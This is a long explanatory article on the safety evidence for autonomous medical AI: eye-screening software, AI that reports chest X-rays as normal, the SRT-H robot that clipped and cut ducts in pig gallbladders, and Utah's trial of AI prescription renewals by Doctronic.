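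A much larger evaluation used more than 200,000 screening visits in England's health service and about 1.2 million images. BioVoice News' *Remidio’s AI for diabetic retinopathy shows strong, balanced performance*, which is based on an announcement by one of the manufacturers, states that 8 of 32 algorithms took part in the final analysis. An evaluation of that size can include enough patients with advanced disease to measure detection properly, which a 900-patient trial cannot. But the results may overstate how well products on the market perform if the manufacturers of weaker ones chose not to take part.

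Studies can also omit patients who are lost to follow-up. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, a prospective study published in June 2026, excluded anyone who did not attend the follow-up screening. This was hard to avoid because the researchers had no reference result for those people, but the study therefore cannot measure the harm done when a patient never returns.

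Autonomous screening has become ordinary practice in some places. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), the maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used it. The company, not the clinician, accepts contractual liability for the result, which the article calls exceptional. This liability gives the company a financial reason to avoid missing disease, although a patient would have to discover the miss before making a claim.

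### Reporting a chest X-ray as normal

An eye-screening program looks for one disease. Software that declares a chest X-ray normal has to rule out every abnormality that matters in the chest, so its specification is much harder to write.

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) explains why hospitals want software to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. Chest X-rays account for about 40% of diagnostic imaging, Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. The paper proposes that the software issue the report on any film it classifies as normal and pass the others to a radiologist. Oxipit, the maker of ChestLink, obtained the first European approval for this use in class IIb, the second-highest risk class. British law currently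 forbids this use because a human operator must sign every report.

In the studies that Nash and colleagues cite, developers set the software very cautiously, so that it flagged more than 99% of abnormal films. In return, it recognised only 28% to 67% of normal films as normal. As with the sepsis alarm, the reliability of its reports depends on how common abnormalities are, and so does the share of work it removes. For 10,000 films and a sensitivity of exactly 99%, the figures would be:

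| Abnormal films | Reported without a radiologist | Abnormal films among them | Rate of wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,530 to 6,040 | 10 | 1 in 253 to 1 in 604 |
| 50% | 1,450 to 3,400 | 50 | 1 in 29 to 1 in 68 |

The first row resembles routine screening. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 review, gives a range of 1% to 20% for abnormalities in chest X-rays. The second row could be a hospital ward of older patients. On the ward, the same software with the same sensitivity would be roughly nine times as likely to be wrong when it reported an X-ray as normal, and it would save less work. A developer who wanted to start safely would therefore restrict the operating domain to people who are probably well.

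Many of the abnormal films in the second row would show only old scars or a worn spine, so the result depends on the definition of "normal" as much as on the arithmetic. There is no agreed definition. Nash and colleagues describe one study that used "normal" only for films without any abnormal finding, even a chronic change or anatomical variant, and "unremarkable" for films with minor ones. A manufacturer could raise its sensitivity or its share of automated reports just by moving findings between those groups.

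Most such software works from a list of findings. A regulator told Macrae that a program might recognise 100 kinds of abnormality, "but it doesn't recognise 'normal'". ChestEye, another Oxipit product, can detect 75 conditions that cover 90% of diagnoses, according to *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm*. Some diagnoses outside the list will still trigger a flag because they resemble something on it. The others will not, and it would be wrong to call those X-rays normal because none of the 75 conditions was found.

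A correct reading of an X-ray may also lead to the wrong advice. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. A radiologist who sees that history on the request form can recommend the scan, but software that receives only the image lacks the information to do so.

### Rare findings inside a high average

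A system with a sensitivity of 99% can still perform poorly for one group, just as an oximeter that is accurate overall can. Suppose a test set has 1,000 abnormal films. Most show pneumonia, fluid or an enlarged heart, and 20 show a small tumour partly hidden behind the heart.

| Finding | Films | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common findings | 980 | 978 | 99.8% |
| Hidden tumour | 20 | 12 | 60% |
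| All abnormal films | 1,000 | 990 | 99.0% |

The software misses two in five of these tumours and still reaches 99% overall. If only 10 of the 1,000 films had shown these tumours, it could have missed every one and still reached 99%. Mistakes on these films also do the most harm, because a few months' delay can let a treatable cancer spread.

Reporting each subtype separately helps, but rare subtypes soon have too few cases to estimate a miss rate precisely. If one film in 1,000 shows the hidden tumour, a study of 10,000 films contains about 10. Even if the software flags all 10, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 26%. Showing that it misses no more than 1% would take about 300 tumours without a miss, which would require about 300,000 films.

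Developers can build a test set faster by collecting known tumours from hospital archives. But those archives contain the tumours that somebody recognised, so the hardest ones are likely to be missing or filed under "normal". The same weakness affects any test that uses a radiologist's report as the correct answer, because a tumour that both the radiologist and the software overlook counts as a success. The effect can be large. In the IDx-DR trial, a separate scan of retinal thickness found 19 patients with swelling at the centre of the retina, and the expert readers had identified only 6 of them from photographs. The software gave 16 of the 19 a positive result, though some of those results may have been due to other damage in the same eye. For chest X-rays, a CT scan or the patient's later history can provide the equivalent check.

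### When nobody looks at the film

The people Macrae interviewed were most uneasy about what some call "hard" triage, where the software removes a film from the radiologists' list and no clinician sees it. One healthcare manager feared that once a film was labelled normal, nobody would care about it, and the patient would turn up six months later with something obvious. Others worried that a hospital would stop keeping enough skilled staff to take over if the software failed. A department that had reorganised its work around instant reports could not easily replace those reports if the supplier closed.

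Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who see only the difficult films may tire faster and lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees need normal films to learn from. They add that the software's many false alarms could bias the radiologists who read the flagged films.

Defenders of autonomous reporting correctly reply that people miss things too. The Thai specialists missed more sight-threatening disease than the software did. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a program, sold by Oxipit, that compares chest X-rays with radiologists' finished reports to look for overlooked tumours, fractures and collapsed lungs. Without autonomous software, patients also often wait for an expert reading, and a report that comes weeks late can do as much harm as a wrong one. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance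 device* reports that England's health service reads only 22% to 26% of chest X-rays on the day of the test.

The reply is strongest on the total number of misses, but the pattern of misses also matters. Radiologists have different weaknesses, so one may catch a tumour that another overlooks. Every hospital using the same version of a program has the same blind spot, and the program may well miss the tumour again on a repeat X-ray. But a developer who learns of the blind spot can correct it everywhere with one update, which is impossible with radiologists.

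Autonomous reporting removes the usual way of discovering errors. Radiology departments find many of them when a second radiologist happens to review an old film. Nash and colleagues suggest sending a random sample of the automated reports to radiologists instead, and a clinician told Macrae that 10% would be a sensible share. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that an evaluation of eye-screening software in England used the same figure for negative results.

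A 10% audit measures the overall error rate well but is poor at finding rare errors. Suppose the software reports 10,000 films as normal and is wrong about 25, two of which show the hidden tumour. The auditors review 1,000 films and can expect to find two or three errors, enough to notice if the rate doubled or tripled over a year. The chance that their sample includes at least one of the two tumours is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used a 1% sample to evaluate Google's eye software after its release. With a 1% sample of the films in this example, the chance would be 2%.

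A hospital can find more of these cases by looking up the previous two years of X-rays for every patient diagnosed with lung cancer and checking which ones the software reported as normal. This takes little work because the list is short, and it concentrates on the errors that did harm. The check comes too late for those patients, but it could reveal a kind of abnormality the software tends to miss long before a random audit would.

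## A surgical robot that removed pig gallbladders on its own

A robot that cuts through the wrong duct does its damage in a second or two, whereas a doctor can still correct a wrong X-ray report if somebody notices it in time. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) described a robot that clipped and cut the tubes of eight pig gallbladders by itself and succeeded every time. The team, mostly from Johns Hopkins University, worked on organs outside the body (*ex vivo*) and published the results in *Science Robotics* that July.

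The gallbladder stores bile, a digestive fluid from the liver. To remove it, a surgeon first clears the tissue around the two tubes that lead to it, the cystic duct for bile and the cystic artery for blood. The surgeon then clips both tubes closed, cuts them, and peels the gallbladder off the liver. SRT-H only clipped and cut the tubes, so "removed" in this section's title overstates what it did. But a mistake in this phase can be very serious, because the main bile duct runs close by and can look like the cystic duct.

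### How the robot plans and moves

SRT-H, short for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, controls a research version of the da Vinci, a robot that surgeons normally steer from a console. It divides the work between two neural networks. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the cycle:

1. Every three seconds, the high-level model takes in the five latest images from the endoscope, the surgeon's main camera.
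2. It produces an instruction in words for the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also produces a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right, and a flag for whether the robot needs correcting.
3. The low-level model receives the correction if the flag is on, and the task instruction if it is off.
4. The low-level model combines this instruction with images from the endoscope and from small cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of movement.

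Because the instructions are in words, a person can read them and override them by speaking. However, *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026), a paper on another surgical robot, notes that SRT-H's planner learned when to move from one step to the next, whereas engineers wrote those conditions by hand in some earlier systems. A reviewer who reads the instruction to cut therefore cannot look up the rule that produced it.

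Both models learned by imitating recorded movements. Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) published over 18,000 of these demonstrations, totaling about 20 hours and recorded on 34 pig specimens, in *ImitateCholec*. Two research assistants without clinical qualifications steered the robot after a surgical resident trained them. The dataset divides the phase into 17 tasks, in which the robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, then places three clips on each tube and cuts it, returning to its starting position after every clip and cut.

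The assistants also deliberately put the instruments in bad positions, as if the robot had missed its grasp, and recorded how to recover. This is sensible preparation, but it covers only the mistakes someone thought to stage.

### Eight successes in eight trials

The robot completed all 17 tasks on all eight specimens, none of which had been used in its training. It corrected itself about six times per specimen, according to ZME Science. A video on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows the clip applier moving toward both tubes at once before a new instruction redirects it to one.

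The high-level model gave the right task instruction 97% of the time and correctly judged whether the robot needed correcting 95% of the time. It picked the right correction, out of 18 kinds of movement, only 70% of the time. At one instruction every three seconds, five minutes of surgery takes 100 instructions, so 97% accuracy would mean about three wrong ones. Most of these errors probably did no harm because the next instruction could reverse them. A cut is irreversible, so the model's accuracy just before the scissors close matters most, and an overall average does not show that.

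In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot took about 41% longer but moved its instruments less, and more smoothly. The team had modified the robot's instruments to make the motions without clipping or cutting, so that the surgeon could work on the same specimens. The comparison therefore measured speed and movement, but not whether the robot's or the surgeon's clips would have held.

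Eight successes in eight trials give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%, by the formula for a run without failures. Counting the 136 tasks as separate trials doesn't lower the bound for a whole operation. The bound per task is 2.2%, but a robot that failed 2.2% of tasks would fail at least one task in a sequence of 17 about 31% of the time. To fail in no more than 1% of operations, it could fail only about one task in 1,700.

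Suppose surgeons injure the main bile duct in 4 of every 1,000 operations, a rate within the range usually quoted. Showing that the robot does no worse would take about 750 operations without such an injury.

The eight trials are better evidence for the narrower claim that a robot trained by imitation can get through a long sequence of tasks on soft tissue that varies from one specimen to the next, and recover from its own small errors. A robot that failed half the time would have had a 1 in 256 chance of succeeding in all eight. The team also tested versions without the corrections, the instrument cameras or the two-level design, and found that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering.

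### What the bench left out

Axel Krieger, whose group built the robot, compared the work to teaching a robot "to navigate any road, in any condition", according to Neuroscience News' *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training*. The bench tests were closer to driving Uber's mapped route in Tempe. Hansen and colleagues report that for the training recordings, people cleared the tissue around the tubes beforehand, a third robot arm held the organ upright, and the camera stayed still. The tests presumably used much the same setup. During the tests, people also loaded the clips and changed the tools, as a surgical nurse would.

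| In a patient | On the bench |
|---|---|
| Bleeding | No blood flow, though the team tried red dye as imitation blood |
| Breathing | The tissue moved only when an instrument moved it |
| Smoke from electric cutting instruments | None, because the robot used clips and scissors |
| Bile leaking from a cut duct | A clamp on the duct prevented it |
| Unusual anatomy | The researchers rejected these specimens |
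| A patient who deteriorates | No patient, and the robot had no input for blood pressure or heart rate |

Hansen and colleagues rejected about 10% of specimens for abnormalities such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. If one patient in ten had such anatomy and the robot always failed on it, the overall failure rate would be at least 10%. The eight successes give no upper limit on the robot's failure rate for these patients.

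The dye test showed that the models could perform well on tissue of a colour they had never seen. But unlike blood, dye does not spurt from an artery, pool around the ducts or keep coming back after someone wipes it away. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review, reports that control software trained under varied conditions worked reliably with blood present, so developers may be able to make these systems handle bleeding better.

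### Two hazards traced to a safe response

| | Bleeding | Unusual anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency | Performance: the cameras cannot see through blood, and the models learned from tissue without blood flow | Specification: the task list assumes two separate tubes and identifies them as left and right |
| Triggering condition | A clip slips off the artery after the cut | The artery crosses in front of the duct |
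| Hazard | The robot closes an instrument on tissue it cannot see | The robot clips or cuts the wrong structure |
| Possible harm | Heavy blood loss, or a clip across the main bile duct | Bleeding, a bile leak or a blocked main duct |
| Possible safe response | Stop clipping and cutting, hold the gallbladder steady and call the surgeon at once | Before the first clip, have the surgeon confirm both tubes, and hand over if there are not exactly two |

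The labels "left" and "right" identify the tubes only by position, and Hansen and colleagues write that the left one is "typically" the cystic duct. Rather than rely on position, a surgeon clears away tissue until only two structures visibly enter the gallbladder, a check called the critical view of safety. People did this for the robot before it started, so they had already made the most important judgement about what was safe to cut.

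Abstention works well for unusual anatomy because the robot can hand over before it has done anything irreversible. Bleeding begins once the operation is under way, when a handover may come too late.

### Why the robot cannot simply stop

A car that pulls over has usually put its passengers in a safer place. A surgical robot that stops leaves the patient under anaesthetic with an unfinished operation, and how dangerous that is depends on the moment:

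- Before the first clip, the robot can let go of the gallbladder and withdraw.
- With the clips on and nothing cut, it can probably wait while the surgeon looks.
- With the scissors halfway through a tube, withdrawing may leave a leak, but finishing the cut makes things worse if it is the wrong tube.
- During bleeding, letting go of the gallbladder may hide the source, and moving any other instrument blindly may injure something else.

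A robot poses some risk even when it holds still. Hansen and colleagues released the pull on the gallbladder after each clip to avoid damaging the tissue, and in a breathing patient the organs would move against a motionless instrument. A single emergency stop is therefore not enough, and the robot needs a planned response for each task.

Some systems do return control to the surgeon when they have too little information. Moghani, Doorenbos and colleagues (2024), in *SuFIA*, built such a robot controller around a large language model and tested it in simulation and on a laboratory robot. Such a system can still fail to detect that it lacks information, as image-reading software sometimes does. Handovers also require a surgeon to be available. Hansen and colleagues justify their work partly by a predicted shortage of about 20,000 general surgeons in the United States by 2030, but a robot that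 needs a surgeon on standby throughout would do little to relieve it.

### Live animals since then

Krieger's group had already operated on live animals with an earlier robot, STAR, which stitched intestine together in 2022. According to DOTmed, STAR needed highly controlled surroundings and precisely labelled tissue. In 2025, another group used software trained in simulation to perform three assisting tasks in a live animal: holding tissue back, picking up gauze and placing clips.

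In the most relevant later study, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (September 2026), Yee, Oh and colleagues attached sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They trained a two-armed robot on the recordings and let it operate on four other live rabbits, using an electric current to cut. The robot completed three of the operations, controlling the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped it at the handover, before the learned software had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

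One incomplete operation in four is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 75%, so the work left to the surgeon is more informative. The team had trained a model to recognise which of four phases the operation had reached, but its predictions matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time, no better than chance. The surgeon therefore pressed a key to select each phase. Yee and colleagues attribute the model's poor performance to distribution shift in the endoscope's images. SRT-H's high-level model performed a similar task well on the bench, but the rabbit results are a reason to doubt that it would do so in a living body.

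Yee and colleagues found that training first on rabbit cadavers reduced errors when they used few recordings from live animals, but made almost no difference when they used all 849.

Other results are mixed or easy to misread. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) ran 600 bench trials of five control methods on surgical subtasks. Its own method completed one sequence 60% of the time and another, on tissue, 80%. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (July 2026) covered two operations on pigs. According to Philenews' Greek-language report *Το ΑΙ μπήκε στο χειρουργείο*, these were complete gallbladder removals in live animals, but surgeons steered the robots remotely, so the operations are evidence about remote control and not about autonomy. One animal had a small bleed, which the surgeons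 dealt with immediately, and the robots needed recalibrating during surgery.

There appears to be no published report of a robot with learned software doing this kind of surgery on a person without a surgeon steering it. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review, puts most commercial surgical robots at level 0, meaning no autonomy.

### The FDA's plans

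In late September 2026, the FDA published a 50-page draft on what manufacturers should submit before selling robotically assisted surgical devices. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) lists the draft's topics, which include system delays, control of instrument position, software, clinical data and training. Many of these concern whether a robot accurately follows a surgeon's hands, so an autonomous robot could do well on delay and position and still clip the wrong duct.

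The FDA will hold a public workshop on 2 and 3 December about the benefits and risks of robots with autonomous or remote capabilities. According to Taylor, it has made finalising the draft guidance a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want the agency to address questions about animal testing and simulation. Both would be central to the case for an autonomous robot because they take place before it is used on patients.

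### Evidence needed before use in people

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It proposes testing them first on benchmarks and then under realistic clinical conditions, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper does not commit the agency to anything, but a similar progression would suit a surgical robot:

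1. **Domain and hazards.** Developers would state which patients and anatomy the robot is for. With surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses, they would also work out a safe response to trouble during each of the 17 tasks.
2. **Simulation.** *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) tests surgical software in a learned simulator, with written criteria for success. For the first clip, for example, the applier must surround the left tube and the clip must stay on. Developers would need to add bleeding and crossed tubes, and check that the software doesn't succeed by clipping whatever is on the left.
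3. **Harder bench trials.** These would include the specimens that Hansen and colleagues rejected, with fluid pumped through the artery and movement that imitates breathing. Developers would need about 300 clean trials for an upper bound of 1%, with separate results for the unusual specimens.
4. **Silent running.** The high-level model needs only endoscope images, so it could produce instructions during ordinary human operations without anyone following them. Researchers could count how often it would have cut too early or failed to ask for help.
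5. **Live animals.** Researchers would interrupt the robot at different tasks and measure how quickly a surgeon could take over and control any bleeding.
6. **First patients.** The robot would start with reversible tasks, such as holding the gallbladder, in patients with clear anatomy. A surgeon would approve every clip and cut.

Simulated operations are important because a model can predict recorded demonstrations well and still operate dangerously. Yee and colleagues compared versions of their software that adapted different amounts of its vision network to surgical images. With more adaptation, the error in predicting the surgeon's recorded movements fell slightly, but the share of simulated runs in which the robot strained dangerously against the entry point in the abdominal wall rose from 6% to 69%. The version with the lowest prediction error was therefore the most dangerous. Developers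 can't judge by safety alone either, because a robot that never moved would never strain against the entry point. Yee and colleagues therefore chose the version that most often completed the approach without a violation.

The final stage would still have to be long. When surgeons moved from open to keyhole gallbladder removal, bile duct injuries became more common for a time. SAGES (2025), a society of surgeons, draws on that experience to argue for careful evaluation of robots that surgeons steer. With an autonomous robot, a frequent problem could appear in the first few dozen patients, but showing that the robot injures the bile duct no more often than surgeons do would take hundreds more, all operated on with the same version of the software.

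## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Most of the systems described so far receive a measurement or an image of the patient's body. Doctronic, an online service that uses AI to renew prescriptions in Utah, works mainly from patients' own answers and a record of what pharmacies have dispensed to them. The hard part of automating a renewal is finding out whether anything about the patient has changed since a clinician chose the drug and the dose.

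### What the software may renew

Utah can temporarily exempt a company from some state rules to let it test a product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains Doctronic's terms. Although it is titled a draft, it has signatures from October 2025. The service went live in December 2025, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

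The software may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it and it is on a list of about 190. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video. A renewal costs $4, and a request goes through five steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
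2. The software checks Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a doctor.
3. It asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and blood tests.
4. It approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor, which is a form of abstention.
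5. The pharmacist receives the renewal with a label showing that it came from an AI system, and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

### When doctors stop checking every renewal

The agreement reduces the doctors' part in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
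| 3 | Everyone later | A monthly sample of 5% to 10% |

Under these terms, doctors would have stopped reviewing every case after 1,250 patients. The state has since made the first step harder. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own and the Office's approval before it can enter phase 2. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance. The agreement names the measures of success, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark for them.

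The trial has moved slowly. In June, the state's status page still listed it in phase 1. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were reviewing every renewal and that the company expected full automation soon. In October, a Hungarian news report, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026), still described a doctor approving each renewal.

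There appears to be no public record of any group of medicines entering phase 2 by December 2026. The agreement's 12 months ended in October, and the Office had said that any continuation would be a separate decision. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) still described the service as available on 19 November, which suggests, but does not prove, that the state extended the agreement.

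The small number of renewals may explain the slow progress. Nonalgorithmic cites company data that local journalists obtained, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made from January to September. If only those completed renewals count, at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250 by then.

### What a pharmacy record leaves out

In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) compared the Surescripts record, which it called a "fill record", with the full health record that a patient's regular doctor might keep, which it called a "clinical narrative". The table lists the office's main categories, with an example of what each could reveal.

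| In a full health record | A change that a fill record can miss |
|---|---|
| Blood tests | The kidneys have weakened, so a drug builds up in the body |
| Blood pressure and heart rate | The treatment now lowers blood pressure too far |
| Diagnoses | A patient on an antidepressant turns out to have bipolar disorder |
| Allergies and bad reactions | The patient reacted badly to a single dose |
| Notes from visits and hospital stays | A hospital doctor stopped the drug, but the prescription still looks active |
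| Clinicians' concerns | The doctor suspects that the patient does not take the tablets |

Patients can fill some of these gaps by answering the software's questions. They can usually report that they have had a rash or become pregnant. But they may not know that they have kidney disease, which often causes no symptoms until it is advanced.

Doctors say that renewals often reveal such changes. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the state's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that when he sees people after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician then has to work out whether the medicine caused it.

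### A renewal that follows every rule

Metformin, a common tablet for type 2 diabetes, is on Doctronic's list. The kidneys remove it from the blood, so doctors check how well a patient's kidneys work. They measure creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys slow down, and use it to estimate how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Under the American label, patients should not take metformin if that estimate is below 30 millilitres a minute, because the drug can accumulate and contribute to lactic acidosis, a rare but often fatal build-up of acid.

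Suppose a 68-year-old woman takes 1,000 milligrams twice a day. Her estimate was 65 when her doctor last renewed the prescription. A blood test three weeks ago showed that it had fallen to 28, but nobody has yet told her or cancelled the prescription. She asks Doctronic for another 90 days.

| Check | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the bottle | The name, drug and dose match | Whether the dose is still safe |
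| Surescripts | No newer prescription | The blood result, which is not a dispensing record |
| Side effects | None | The drug can build up before she feels ill |
| New illnesses | None that she knows of | Kidney disease that nobody has told her about |
| Blood tests | She had one three weeks ago | The result |
| Pharmacist | The same drug and dose as before | The result, unless the pharmacy can see it |

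The check on blood tests is the most misleading. The agreement requires the software to ask about "completion of appropriate surveillance laboratory tests", and she has completed hers. All her answers are true, and no rule in the software would stop the renewal.

This is an insufficiency of specification, because the required inputs leave out a fact that the dose's safety depends on. The triggering condition is a fall in kidney function that the patient does not know about. More accurate software with the same inputs would make the same decision. Sending difficult cases to a doctor does not help either, because this case looks easy. Jaiswal and colleagues made this point in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted in Nonalgorithmic: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." They add that public documents do not show whether the software has access to laboratory results or doctors'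 notes.

The example is invented, and neither Doctronic nor the state has reported such a case. One possible remedy is for the software to stop and ask when a kidney result is missing, instead of continuing as though the result were normal. This resembles the design requirement for the insulin pump that loses contact with the feed pump.

### The drug list as an operating domain

The list of medicines restricts the operating domain, much as Uber's mapped routes and speed limit did. Leaving out controlled substances, for example, removes much of the incentive to deceive the software. Doctors and pharmacists licensed in Utah reviewed the list before launch, and the state says it removed several medicines they considered riskier.

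The list appears to include drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, although the Office states in its memorandum that it excludes them. One is metformin, which the Office names in the same memorandum as a drug for which creatinine matters. The list also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and sacubitril-valsartan, a treatment for heart failure, both of which need blood tests for safe use. Doctronic proposed to cover the medicines most commonly prescribed in Utah, but how often doctors prescribe a drug is a poor guide to whether it is safe to renew without a test. The list also contains melatonin and vitamin E, for which a full health record would rarely matter.

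The list also restricts drugs but includes little about patients, a gap similar to the one in Uber's limits concerning pedestrians. Renewing metformin is safe for most people who take it and dangerous for a few. To address the kidney hazard, a restriction would have to cover both the drug and the patient, for instance by allowing metformin only for adults with an acceptable kidney test result from the past year.

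### Three options for health records

The memorandum sets out three ways to deal with the missing records:

- **Option A, a requirement.** Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's health record from another provider, or if the patient agreed to a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician on the first or second visit to the site.
- **Option B, encouragement.** Doctronic would have to recommend one of those two steps. Patients who declined would give a reason and could still get the renewal.
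- **Option C, no change.**

The Office recommended option B. It objected to option A mainly because that option would shut out people who have no regular doctor or whose doctor's system does not share records. The Office cites an estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. These people may gain the most from an easier way to renew prescriptions.

It also argued that option A would add little safety, because the list already excludes the drugs for which a full record matters most and because doctors review every renewal in phase 1. The first reason depends on the doubtful claim about laboratory monitoring. The second applies only during phase 1, so it cannot justify leaving records optional in later phases.

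Option B would show why patients decline to share their records, but if the woman taking metformin declined, her renewal would still go ahead. She could satisfy Option A with a video appointment, but without a blood test or her old records, the clinician would have no more information about her kidneys than the software had.

A narrower rule would require a test result only for medicines whose safety depends on one. Some patients would have to get a blood test before renewing, but people renewing an allergy tablet would be unaffected. The Office took roughly this approach to a few medicines later in the same memorandum.

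### Changes for particular medicines

Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had criticised several drugs on the list. The Office consulted clinical experts and then proposed new rules for those drugs.

| Medicine | Used for | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide | Irregular heartbeat | Remove it, along with other drugs of its kind |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Preventing blood clots | Before each renewal, ask about bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, interacting painkillers and medical procedures, and send any "yes" to a doctor. Start with a 30-day supply, then require a doctor's visit at about day 90, a review twice a year and current blood results |
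| Methylprednisolone, prednisone (steroids) | Inflammation | Never automatically renew a short course with a tapering dose. For long-term prednisone, require a doctor's visit at day 60 and every three months after that |
| Chlorthalidone | High blood pressure | Require a basic blood panel within 30 days of the first renewal and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

These rules fit the hazards much better than a general recommendation to share records. Chlorthalidone makes the kidneys excrete more salt and water, which can disturb blood levels of sodium and potassium, and the basic panel measures both. The rule for the clot-preventing drugs requires the kind of information that the woman taking metformin could not supply.

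But the Office applied this reasoning unevenly. Hydrochlorothiazide, a close relative of chlorthalidone, is on the list but has no rule of its own. The memorandum does not name ticagrelor either, although ticagrelor prevents clots in much the same way as clopidogrel. Metformin also has no new rule, even though the memorandum uses it to explain why blood tests matter.

It is unclear how many of the proposals took effect. In its answer about changes to the contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy mentions the new threshold for phase 2 and the removal of flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug. It does not mention option B or the rules for the other medicines.

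### Is an ordinary renewal any better informed?

The state's best argument is that ordinary renewals are often based on little information too. In many practices, a doctor covering for a colleague works through renewal requests without looking closely at recent tests. Video-consultation companies renew medicines for people whose records they have never seen. Pharmacists in Utah may dispense an emergency refill of an uncontrolled medicine without the prescriber's permission, either for 30 days or in the quantity last dispensed. Requiring Doctronic to have a full health record would hold it to a higher standard than several existing services.

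Going without medicine is also dangerous. The Office cites estimates that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year and costs $100 billion to $300 billion. In MS NOW's *Letting AI process refills is the wrong solution to a pressing problem*, an emergency physician describes a woman in her 60s who had run out of the blood-pressure tablets she had taken successfully for five years. She could not see her own doctor for weeks, so she waited four hours in an emergency department at night for a prescription. The physician still opposes Utah's trial, arguing that it gives up on the relationship between doctor and patient instead of repairing it.

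Doctronic could probably have helped that woman. The national figures are less useful, because people also go without their medicines when they forget them, cannot afford them or dislike the side effects. Faster renewals would prevent only the harm that comes from prescriptions running out, and the Office does not estimate how much of the total that is.

The comparison with ordinary practice also has weaknesses, most of which the Office acknowledges. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Emergency and urgent care also deal mostly with short-term problems, while Doctronic deals with long-term illness, where past results matter most. The pharmacists' emergency refill is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it is meant to supply a patient until a prescriber can decide, and Doctronic takes over that decision.

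A safety case claiming that Doctronic is no worse than ordinary practice would need an error rate for each. The Office concedes that precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited. Researchers could estimate both error rates by taking 1,000 metformin renewals from Doctronic and 1,000 from ordinary clinics, testing every patient's kidney function, and counting how many in each group should not have received the drug. They would have to allow for differences between the two groups. People without a regular doctor have the most to gain from Doctronic but are the least likely to have had a recent blood test, so some would have no result to look up.

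### What "99% agreement" measured

Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study in which its AI and clinicians agreed on treatment in 99.2% of cases. The study covered 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone, not renewals. Urgent-care patients mostly have a new complaint that they can describe, so the result is little evidence of whether the software can recognise that an old prescription has become unsafe. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of these cases, which suggests that many different diagnoses led to similar treatment or that the test of agreement was loose. Both of Doctronic's founders co-authored the study.

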